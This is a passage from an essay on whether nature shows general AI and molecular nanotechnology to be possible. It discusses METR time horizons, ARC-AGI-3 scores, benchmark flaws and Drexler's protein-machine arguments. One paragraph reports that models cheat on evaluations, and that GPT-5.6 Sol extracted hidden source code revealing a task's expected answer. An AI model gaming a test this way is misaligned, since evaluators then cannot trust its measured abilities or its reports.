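The rule leaves out how close researchers are to the goal, which Davidson acknowledges may be the most important evidence. Between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026, the rule would have lowered the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, because six more years had passed without success. In those years, language models went from writing uneven paragraphs to writing large amounts of working software. Davidson intended the result as a starting point for people to adjust when they have such evidence.

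### Forecasts from trends in AI

Forecasters now have enough of that evidence to start from the performance of AI systems. They most often use the time horizon measured by METR, an American research organisation. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Forecasters then extend the trend in time horizons, as Moravec did with the price of computing.

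Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that if the horizon doubles every 170 days, then in about four years AI systems will complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time. Four years contain between eight and nine doublings, which would multiply the horizon by nearly 400, from about 25 minutes to a working month. The essay suggests that AI research might speed up substantially at that point, but expresses little confidence in extending the trend so far, partly because growth in computing may slow down.

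Forecasters still need to choose a threshold to get a date from a trend like this. Cotra based hers on the brain, whereas these forecasters base theirs on the work they expect AI to do. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, guessed that AI systems would begin to improve themselves seriously once their horizon was between a few weeks and a few months. This is easier to discuss than 10³⁵ operations, since people know what a month's work looks like. But it is also a judgement, and tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring may be easier for AI than a month of ordinary work. In May 2026 METR said that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so forecasters have to extrapolate well beyond the reliable measurements to reach their threshold.

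Broader measures, such as Epoch AI's capability index, combine results from many tests into a single score, so forecasters can compare systems even when an old test has become too easy. Changes in the score show how fast systems are improving, but no particular score is defined as general AI. Other researchers measure how much AI speeds up the work of AI developers, which bears directly on whether progress will accelerate. However, people can easily misjudge how much time a tool has saved them, and faster coding does not speed up an experiment delayed by a lack of chips.

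The AI Futures Project combines several of these measures in a forecast that it updates regularly. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group estimates how much effective computation such a system needs by extending METR's trend, and its 2026 update also takes account of research speed-up and company revenue. Like Cotra, the group compares the computation required with a growing supply, but it bases the requirement on tests of AI systems.

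These methods still rely on the natural example in small ways. They measure a task's length by the time a skilled person takes to do it, and some forecasters still compare training runs with the brain's computation as a rough check. But drawing METR's curve and extending it to month-long tasks requires no knowledge of neurons.

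## What working AI systems add to the argument

METR's curve records what machines have already done, which is a different kind of evidence from the existence of brains. A brain shows that physics allows a certain ability. A program with the same ability also shows that people can build it, on an ordinary computer, at a price somebody has paid. We then don't need to ask whether chaos or an incomplete wiring diagram of the brain would prevent people from building it, though the program is evidence only for the abilities it has.

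What working AI systems show depends on which factor of the earlier calculation a person doubted. A single working system is enough to refute someone who thought that no digital computer could hold a long conversation. That person can still believe that computers can't have other abilities, but has to specify which ones.

Someone who doubted that human methods could produce general AI should now doubt it less, because those methods have already produced so many of its parts. In the earlier illustration, factors of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 gave a 24 percent chance of general AI by 2100. Raising the 0.6 to 0.9 increases that chance to 36 percent. More facts about brains would be unlikely to justify such a change.

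Companies have shown that they will pay for attempts to build general AI, but they might still decide to stop. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and that AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown. The restraint was limited, since by November 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates "High" for the ability to improve AI, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

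### What the newest systems can do

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built a set of turn-based computer games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. In tests with about 500 members of the public, people could solve every game. The first AI systems to try them could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent for two leading models of early 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

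The gap between the two scores comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model retains between moves. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still an eightfold gain within months.

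The Standard harness is the right one for comparing companies, but the other harness may be fairer for comparing a machine with a person, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. Astra, using that other harness, took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. It still says it is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended.

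METR's time horizons cover longer work but have become hard to interpret. The older tasks are too short to measure the best models, and timing people on longer ones means paying skilled workers for weeks. Models also cheat by exploiting faults in the tests. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) found that the model's horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as successes, counted them as failures or excluded them.

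In November METR published results from a task set that includes much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, writes that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Many of the new times are estimates. The models did badly on METR's tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

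#### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of that weakness. The study gave agents the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credits to answer each question. The human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as conference reviewers.

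The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 AI experts surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to the humans' initial ones, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and they finished with more than half the budget for model use unspent.

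Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew a machine had written them, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Blind reviewers might have given slightly higher marks, but the papers broke the conference's page limit and would have failed on that alone. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Neither model is the latest, and Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research of this kind.

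Data from AI companies suggest that AI is already contributing to AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research, with access to internal data. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

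OpenAI's results are much weaker than METR's. If agents succeed 46 percent of the time on tasks of two to four hours, their 50 percent horizon on OpenAI's own work is about three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is growing, and that tests with automatic scoring exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. He is probably right about the scoring. Part of the difference may also come from the people METR times. In 2025, METR found that its outside testers took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's own maintainers to fix the same problems, so a task that takes one of its testers a week may take an experienced colleague a day.

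### Whether the tests measure ability

Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that general AI is impossible because nobody can model a mind, argue in detail that test scores are mostly an illusion. If so, working systems would add little to the argument for general AI. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored around 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The staff also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official answers from memory, which suggests that the answers had been in the training data.

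Memorised answers raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models failed them, so the 59.4 percent fault rate does not apply to the whole set of 500. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16 percent of the set. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would have scored about 84 percent, so by 2026 the benchmark could hardly distinguish a very good programmer from a perfect one.

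Landgrebe and Smith also point to SWE-bench Pro, which uses some private code to prevent memorisation. Leading models scored only about 23 percent when it launched in 2025. They acknowledge that its problems are also harder, and leading models have since done far better. They report that some commercial models could guess wrong options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

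The same habits affect newer results. Live Science quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to get the highest score. After Astra launched, OpenAI's published hallucination rate for it (how often it states false things) went from 4.2 percent to 2.0 percent and back again. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra showed no gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on its combined index.

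Landgrebe and Smith concede that a flawed test does not show that a machine lacks the ability being tested. They predict that machines will fail tests that are continually renewed and withheld from training. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to such a test because its scored games are not public, and its results count against the prediction. They could reasonably reply that games with fixed rules are still a narrow sample of new situations.

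Unsolved problems in mathematics are a cleaner test because they have no known answers to leak. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks posed in the 1970s. Discussing earlier and smaller results, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AI proofs mostly recombine known techniques, and that some open problems are merely obscure. But this conjecture was not obscure, and people also prove many theorems by recombining known techniques. If the proof is sound, memorised answers cannot explain what the best systems do in mathematics.

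#### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, whose view of human generality came up earlier, does not rest his case on bad tests. He thinks the design of language models will prevent them from reaching human level. These models produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time. In talks since 2023 he has argued that if each token has a chance *e* of leading the answer astray, then

*P(a correct answer of n tokens) = (1 − e)ⁿ*

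If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is right 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is almost never right.

The formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. That was roughly true of early chatbots, but current systems often check their work and correct it. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested found a result that seemed to overturn its conclusion, checked the statistics and discovered an error. But the agents could not recognise that a whole line of research was failing, so LeCun's complaint that such systems plan poorly still looks strong. He also says that they lack a model of how the world works. ARC Prize saw Astra write compact rules for how each game behaved and use them to plan ahead. Those rules are a simple world model, but this is little evidence of whether such systems can model a world of liquids, cloth and other people.

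Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, stresses reliability. He and his co-authors describe an experiment in which people and models rated news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. They also cite medical systems that still answered correctly when researchers removed information the answer required, but did worse after small changes to the question. Unreliability limits how far people can trust a system to work alone, even if it performs very well on average.

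AI systems still have trouble with factual recall. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes a recall test that penalises false answers, on which the best model scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The economic evidence that Marcus and his co-authors cite is weaker, because it consists mostly of studies and forecasts from 2023 to 2025, before companies had systems that could work for hours unsupervised.

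### Whether human-level AI has already arrived

At the other extreme, some people think the general AI that futurists argued was possible already exists. In a *Nature* comment of February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that current language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their starting point, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to agreeing in September, when he suggested that people would look back on Astra as the moment of AGI.

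Chen and his co-authors hold AI to no higher standard than we hold people. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they don't require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike way of thinking, because no individual person is perfect or universal. They sort the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and revolutionary science. They say that models have reached the first two, and that hardly any people reach the third.

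Their comparison with individuals is partly fair. Most people could not write a NeurIPS paper either, so the rejected papers do not refute their claim. But ordinary people also do things that no olympiad tests, such as learning a new job over several months and remembering what happened last week. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories under Hendrycks's definition. Harnesses can make up for some of this with notes, but notes are a poor substitute for months of practice. If "almost all cognitive tasks" includes these everyday abilities, the 2026 evidence does not yet support the claim.

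The definition also shifts. Daniel Story, responding at Daily Nous, noticed that the comment starts from human tasks but then calls it an "anthropocentric bias" to require tasks that involve moving a body. Testing a machine on human tasks already applies a human standard. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the argument switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term with its own history.

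The history of the term "artificial general intelligence" supports neither side completely. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term became popular among researchers frustrated with systems built for a single task, such as Deep Blue. Compared with Deep Blue, a model that writes software, drafts contracts and translates Portuguese is plainly general. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on the military dangers of nanotechnology. But he meant systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, and nothing available in 2026 meets that standard.

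The critics' standards have problems too. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus appeal to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but they fault language models for having no persistent goals of their own. The definition doesn't require this, since Legg and Hutter's agents receive their goals from outside, as a stream of rewards. Reliability is reasonable to ask for, but the critics don't say how reliable a system must be to pass, and people also make confident mistakes.

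#### Behaviour and mechanism

Other critics reject judging intelligence by behaviour. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, wrote at Daily Nous that a large enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test without being intelligent. His point is that behaviour alone cannot define intelligence, and he knows that the table would be impossibly large. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ exchanges of 100 tokens, so a model that fits on a rack of computers must be doing something other than looking answers up. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we know language models work by predicting tokens, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. By the same reasoning, people would not count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained neurons.

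Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* comment to functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of what it does. The argument from nature does not depend on functionalism if we judge intelligence only by outputs, as Chalmers does. How a machine works still matters as a clue to how it will behave in cases no one has tested.

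### The brain as a target

Chen and his co-authors also answer the complaint that models need far more data than children do. They write that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of the finished skill, but engineers care how long the learning takes. As machines match more human abilities, researchers cite the brain less often to prove that intelligence is possible and more often as a standard of efficiency their own systems don't meet.

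By the age of 13, a child has heard at most about 100 million words. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, roughly 100,000 times as many. The energy gap is smaller. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours in 18 years. Meta's published figures imply that training the largest Llama 3.1 took about 21,600 megawatt-hours for the chips alone, nearly 7,000 times as much.

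Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argues from such gaps that a much better way of learning exists, and he takes people as the proof. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that a teenager can learn to drive with about ten hours of practice. This is again an argument from nature, with a narrower X. Since brains can learn language from 100 million words, it is possible for a physical system to do so.

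The usual reply, which also came up with van Rooij's proof, is that evolution had already done much of the learning before the child was born. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement but doubts that it explains mathematics or programming, which are much too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. His answer is good but incomplete. People invented mathematics, programming languages and roads to suit the brains they had, so it is not surprising that brains learn them quickly.

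The small size of the genome, which Kurzweil points out, also limits what evolution can have passed on. A human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, including all its repetition, while the largest Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 billion. Evolution therefore cannot have stored anything like the contents of a language model in a newborn's genes. It must have supplied mostly a compact recipe for growing a brain that learns well, and Sutskever hopes to find an equivalent of that recipe. The reply about prior learning thus doesn't rule out his goal, but it makes the goal look harder to reach, because the recipe may have taken an enormous search to discover.

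LeCun questions the numbers themselves. In four years, he calculates, a child is awake for about 16,000 hours while the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second:

*16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes*

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that machines should learn from video as well as text. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason, so the amount of visual data cannot explain why humans learn efficiently.

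People may also need less data because they do more computation on each piece of it. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, a child's brain performs about 4 × 10²³ operations in 13 years, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for every word the child hears. Llama 3.1 used about 3 × 10¹² for every word it was trained on, over a thousand times fewer. The comparison is crude because most of the brain's work has nothing to do with words, but it suggests that extra computation may explain part of the child's advantage. Sutskever also warned that neurons may compute more than we think.

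Some of the gap has turned out to be avoidable. Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train models on no more than 100 million words. On some tests, mainly of grammar, the best entries in the first year beat models trained on trillions of words. But these entries learned few facts and reason poorly, and many were trained on the same text repeatedly, which is another way of using more computation to make up for limited data.

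Comparisons of energy use between AI systems and brains need similar care. Meta trained Llama once and anyone can copy the result, whereas every person has to learn separately. By common estimates from 2025, a chatbot used about a third of a watt-hour for a typical short answer, about as much as a brain uses in a minute. The brain compares better on long tasks. ARC Prize calculates that the electricity for a human brain to attempt one of its games would cost less than a tenth of a cent, while its Standard run of Astra cost $26,098 in total. That price covers chips and profit as well as electricity, so it exaggerates the difference in energy. The example of the brain does not show whether silicon chips could ever use so little energy.

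## The living cell as precedent for molecular machines

Biologists understand the cell's machines far better than they understand the brain, so the argument from nature should work better for nanotechnology than for general AI. They can separate a ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, into more than 50 molecules that form a working ribosome again when mixed in a test tube. *Molecular engineering*, Drexler's 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, used facts like this to argue for artificial machinery that works with atomic precision.

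Drexler says he proceeds "by close analogies" with nature and technology rather than by mathematical proof. He points out that people often accept new devices on these grounds. In his example, nobody needs proof that a zirconium clock would work, because clocks made of other metals do. But that clock changes only the metal, whereas Drexler's plan changes the material, the surroundings and the way the machines are controlled. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how close the analogy remains at each step.

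### From proteins to harder machines

Engineers make computer chips by cutting ever finer patterns into a large piece of material. This method handles atoms in bulk, so irregularities matter more as the parts shrink. Cells build from single molecules instead, and Drexler proposed starting with the tools cells use. People would first learn to design new proteins, which bacteria could make from synthetic genes. They would then combine these proteins into machines, and use the machines to build a second generation from harder materials.

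To show that protein machines are feasible, he matched the parts of ordinary machinery with molecules that do similar jobs. The table gives some of his examples.

| Machine part | Its job | Molecular example |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | Transmits tension | Collagen, the protein in tendons |
| Motor | Turns a shaft | The motor bacteria use to swim |
| Bearing | Supports a moving part | A single chemical bond that can rotate |
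| Clamp | Holds a workpiece | The part of an enzyme that grips a molecule |
| Conveyor belt | Moves components | RNA passing through a ribosome (a partial match) |
| Production line | Builds devices | Ribosomes and series of enzymes |
| Numerical control | Stores and reads programs | The genetic system |

Since nature contains all these parts, Drexler concludes that people can build powered mechanical systems on a molecular scale. But nature does not contain every combination of them. For example, a ribosome follows a program but can only add amino acids to the end of a chain. Drexler wants a manipulator that can hold many different molecular tools and apply them anywhere on a workpiece. He infers from large machines, not from cells, that such manipulators are "presumably" feasible.

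Cells also provide evidence about accuracy. Drexler cites organisms that make only about one error for every 10¹¹ units of DNA they copy. They achieve this by checking their work, and he gives a rule for the result:

*final error rate ≈ error rate before checking × share of errors that the check misses*

If a machine made one error in 100,000 steps and its check missed one error in a million, the final error rate would be one in 10¹¹ steps. A part that took 100 million steps to build would then have a 0.1 percent chance of containing an error. But a cell checks new DNA against the old strand, which determines what the new one should be. A machine building a solid block would need some other check, and we can't infer how well that check would work from the accuracy of DNA copying.

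The natural precedent does not cover the second generation of molecular machines. Proteins need water and moderate temperatures, so Drexler proposed using protein machines to make compact parts with strong bonds running in all three dimensions. Machines made of these parts could work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures, and build things that proteins cannot. In *Engines of Construction*, the first chapter of his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler compares this to people using hands of flesh to make tools of steel. He acknowledges that "No cell, for example, makes diamond fiber", and that his proposed robot-like arms would be unlike anything in a living cell.

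Drexler supports this step by pointing out that chemists already make rigid molecules, including cubes and strained rings, by mixing ingredients and letting them collide. He reasons that a machine able to choose which atoms meet should be able to make much more. That is a sensible extrapolation, but it concerns making the parts. Neither it nor the cell shows that a machine made from those parts would run. The physicist Richard Jones makes the same distinction in *NanoDebate* (2005), accepting biology as an existence proof for radical nanotechnology but not necessarily for Drexler's version.

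### How the forecast about protein design turned out

The first step was a testable forecast. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually of 20 kinds, that works only after folding into a particular shape. In 1981 nobody could reliably predict a natural protein's shape from its sequence, and some biochemists doubted that anyone would design new proteins soon.

Drexler replied that design should be easier than prediction. Someone predicting folds has to work with the proteins evolution produced, and natural selection doesn't require their folds to be predictable. Most mutations make a fold less stable, and selection removes them only when the protein starts to fail. Natural proteins therefore tend to become barely stable, which makes their folds hard to predict. An engineer can choose sequences whose folds are stable and predictable.

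He also argued from the number of sequences available. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have

*20¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹³⁰⁰*

different sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, about 10⁶⁰⁰ would remain. This shows that usable sequences probably exist, but not that anyone can find one, since random guessing would take around 10⁷⁰⁰ attempts. To narrow the search, Drexler relied on chemical know-how, such as placing charged and water-repelling amino acids where they would hold the intended shape together.

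Drexler was right that people would design new proteins before they could reliably predict how natural ones fold. In a 1988 note, he cited alpha-4, a small protein that William DeGrado and his colleagues had designed from scratch. Folding stabilised it by 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of its size, so he was also right that designed proteins could be more stable than natural ones. In 2003, David Baker's group at the University of Washington made Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold nobody had seen in nature. Reliable prediction of natural folds came only in 2020, with Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2.

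Designing useful proteins took much longer than designing stable ones. In *Engines of Construction*, Drexler quotes a biotechnologist who asked whether designing new enzymes was 10 or 15 years away and answered, "Perhaps not that long". The first computer-designed enzymes for reactions with no natural enzyme appeared in 2008, and they were far slower than typical natural enzymes. When Baker's group published a general method for designing stable proteins in 2012, the group said that nearly all earlier protein engineering had repurposed natural proteins, according to Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology milestone general method for designing stable proteins*. In 2016 the group titled a review "The coming of age of de novo protein design", as Foresight Institute's *From de novo protein design to molecular machine systems* reports.

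In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on particles of designed protein, so by then protein design was achievable in practice, the strictest grade of possibility. In 2024 Baker received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the other half for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold 2.

How researchers finally made protein design easier does not quite fit Drexler's argument. He had separated the engineer's problem from the scientist's, so that design could go ahead without a solution to prediction. But much of the recent progress in design came from neural networks closely related to those that predict structures. Researchers trained these networks on well over 100,000 measured structures, most of them of natural proteins, so engineers did benefit from understanding nature's proteins. In a later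 essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler calls protein design "possible, yet remarkably difficult" and describes 40 years of disappointing progress before AI removed the obstacle.

Drexler also wrote in 1981 that if proteins proved too hard to design, engineers could use another chain molecule that coiled more predictably. DNA turned out to suit this role well. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded a long strand of viral DNA into chosen shapes, using about 200 short strands as staples. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the simple pairing rules of DNA with the complicated interactions between amino acids. This alternative made Drexler's forecast safer, because it no longer depended on protein design alone.

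Progress on designed proteins that move has been slower. *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (Courbet, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a protein axle and a ring designed to fit around it. The parts assembled as planned, but they had no fuel to turn them in one direction. *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track* (Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-legged protein that does move in a chosen direction. Each foot is a natural protein that grips the DNA only when a particular small molecule is present. The walker took 16-nanometre steps as the researchers washed three solutions over it in turn.

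Nilsson and colleagues directed their walker by changing the solution every seven seconds, whereas kinesin, a natural motor that carries loads inside cells, can take about 100 steps a second without anyone directing it. They write that no designed molecular motor yet matches natural ones for speed, efficiency or the number of steps it takes before falling off. Their walker is still good evidence for Drexler's second step, because it moves in a way that none of its parts can alone. But 45 years after his paper, people have only begun to make the kind of machine that is common in nature.

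### "If it were possible, organisms would use it"

Drexler anticipated the objection that if complex molecular machines beyond those in cells were possible and useful, organisms would already have them. He replied that the same reasoning would prove that bone is a better structural material than graphite composite and that wheel-based technology is impossible or useless. He argued that evolution is limited less by physics than by what it can reach in small steps, so the absence of a machine from organisms "in no way suggests its infeasibility".

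*Engines of Construction* adds a reason why evolution kept to proteins. Cells make proteins with a single specialised system of DNA, RNA and ribosomes. An organism could switch to another material only by replacing much of that system while staying alive. Half of a diamond-making system would probably do a bacterium no good, so selection would not preserve it while the other half evolved.

This refutes the critics' inference as a general rule. But as with superintelligence, it only removes an objection and does not show that molecular assemblers are possible.

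"In no way" is also slightly too strong. Let *q* be the chance that evolution would have produced a machine if physics allowed it. Then, assuming that biologists would have noticed it,

*odds that it is possible, after finding it absent = odds before × (1 − q)*

If *q* is 1 percent, a thing's absence from nature barely changes the odds that it can be built. If *q* is 90 percent, its absence cuts those odds to a tenth. Evolution alters enzymes easily, so if no enzyme exists for a simple reaction that would benefit many organisms, that is fair evidence that such an enzyme is hard to make. For diamond machinery that works in a vacuum, *q* must be tiny, because no series of small, useful changes seems to lead there from a cell. Drexler's conclusion therefore holds for the machines he cared about most.

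His answer is consistent with his use of nature as a guide, because presence and absence are different kinds of evidence. One bacterial motor proves that molecular motors are possible, while the lack of a diamond motor proves very little. But the more completely evolution was cut off from second-generation machines, the less organisms can show about whether such machines would work. He can't dismiss a machine's absence from nature as uninformative and also cite nature as a precedent for that machine.

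The assemblers in *Engines of Creation* copied themselves, which was their closest resemblance to cells, but Drexler later dropped this feature. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an anniversary edition, Drexler (2006) writes that further study showed self-copying to be needlessly complex and inefficient. His case rested mainly on calculation by the time of *Nanosystems* (1992), which instead describes factories that could fit on a desk and no more need to reproduce than a car factory does.

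### Exploratory engineering

This kind of calculation is exploratory engineering, the method that Armstrong and Sandberg also used, and Drexler sometimes calls it theoretical applied science. Its subject, in words that Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, is "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than what people will do at a particular time. Drexler's model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight and published it in 1903:

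*speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass)*

A rocket has to gain about 9.4 kilometres a second to reach orbit, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. If it burns hydrogen and oxygen and the exhaust leaves at 4.4 kilometres a second, the rocket equation gives a fully fuelled weight about 8.5 times the empty weight. That is difficult but clearly physically possible. The equation did not show that the first satellite would be launched in 1957, or that military missile programmes would pay for most of the work.

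The method depends on leaving wide margins. An engineer only has to show that a design is good enough, while a scientist looking for an exact law can be wrong because of an error in the tenth decimal place. In Drexler's example, the designer of a suspension bridge does not need to know the exact load on a cable or the exact load that would break it, as long as the first is certainly smaller than the second.

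The same approach works for the shaking that heat causes in a molecular arm. If the arm holds its tip in place like a spring of stiffness *s*, the chance that at any moment the tip is more than a distance *r* to one side of its target is

*P = e^(−sr² ÷ 2kT)*

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. *Nanosystems* proposes to position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, as Open Philanthropy notes. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 5 newtons per metre would be outside that limit about one time in 400. At 10 newtons per metre it would be outside about six times in a million, and at 20 only about three times in 100 billion. An engineer therefore doesn't need the exact stiffness, only good reason to think it exceeds 20. The calculation also explains why Drexler wanted materials stiffer than protein.

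Conservative assumptions give a lower bound on how well a future technology should perform. In 1981 Drexler assumed that one element of a molecular computer would fill a cube a tenth of a micrometre across, containing about 100 million atoms. That gives 10¹⁵ elements per cubic centimetre, which he expected to prove "quite conservative". For storage alone it did, since by 2025 flash-memory chips held roughly that many bits per cubic centimetre of their memory layers. But manufacturers reached that density by improving the conventional methods that Drexler expected molecular machinery to surpass. The bound was sound, but it did not show which technology would reach it. Success with a different technology can remove part of the reason for building the original design.

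An analysis of this kind can answer the objection that heat or quantum uncertainty must make molecular machines unworkable. If the calculation is right and leaves a wide margin, the objection fails, even though nobody has built the machine. Such an analysis can rebut a claim of impossibility much as a natural example would, even for things that don't exist in nature. According to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler meant *Nanosystems* to argue for feasibility in principle, and to do so more conservatively than *Engines of Creation*.

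Wide margins do not protect against problems that the analysis leaves out. An arm with twice the stiffness it needs to hold its tip steady could still fail because the tip reacts with the wrong atom or a stray molecule jams a bearing. Small doubts also add up in a large design. If a factory needed 20 subsystems and each independently had a 95 percent chance of working, the whole factory would have only a 36 percent chance. Drexler's best reply is that engineers could build most subsystems in several ways, but a shared obstacle could block them all, as with the routes to general AI.

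In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the technical case in Drexler's *Nanosystems*. His anniversary edition quotes the committee's finding that quantities such as error rates and speed of operation "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". The committee recommended experiments to connect the theory with practice. Drexler welcomed the report as an informed judgement after years of hostility, but it is much more cautious than his 1986 claim that assemblers "definitely are feasible".

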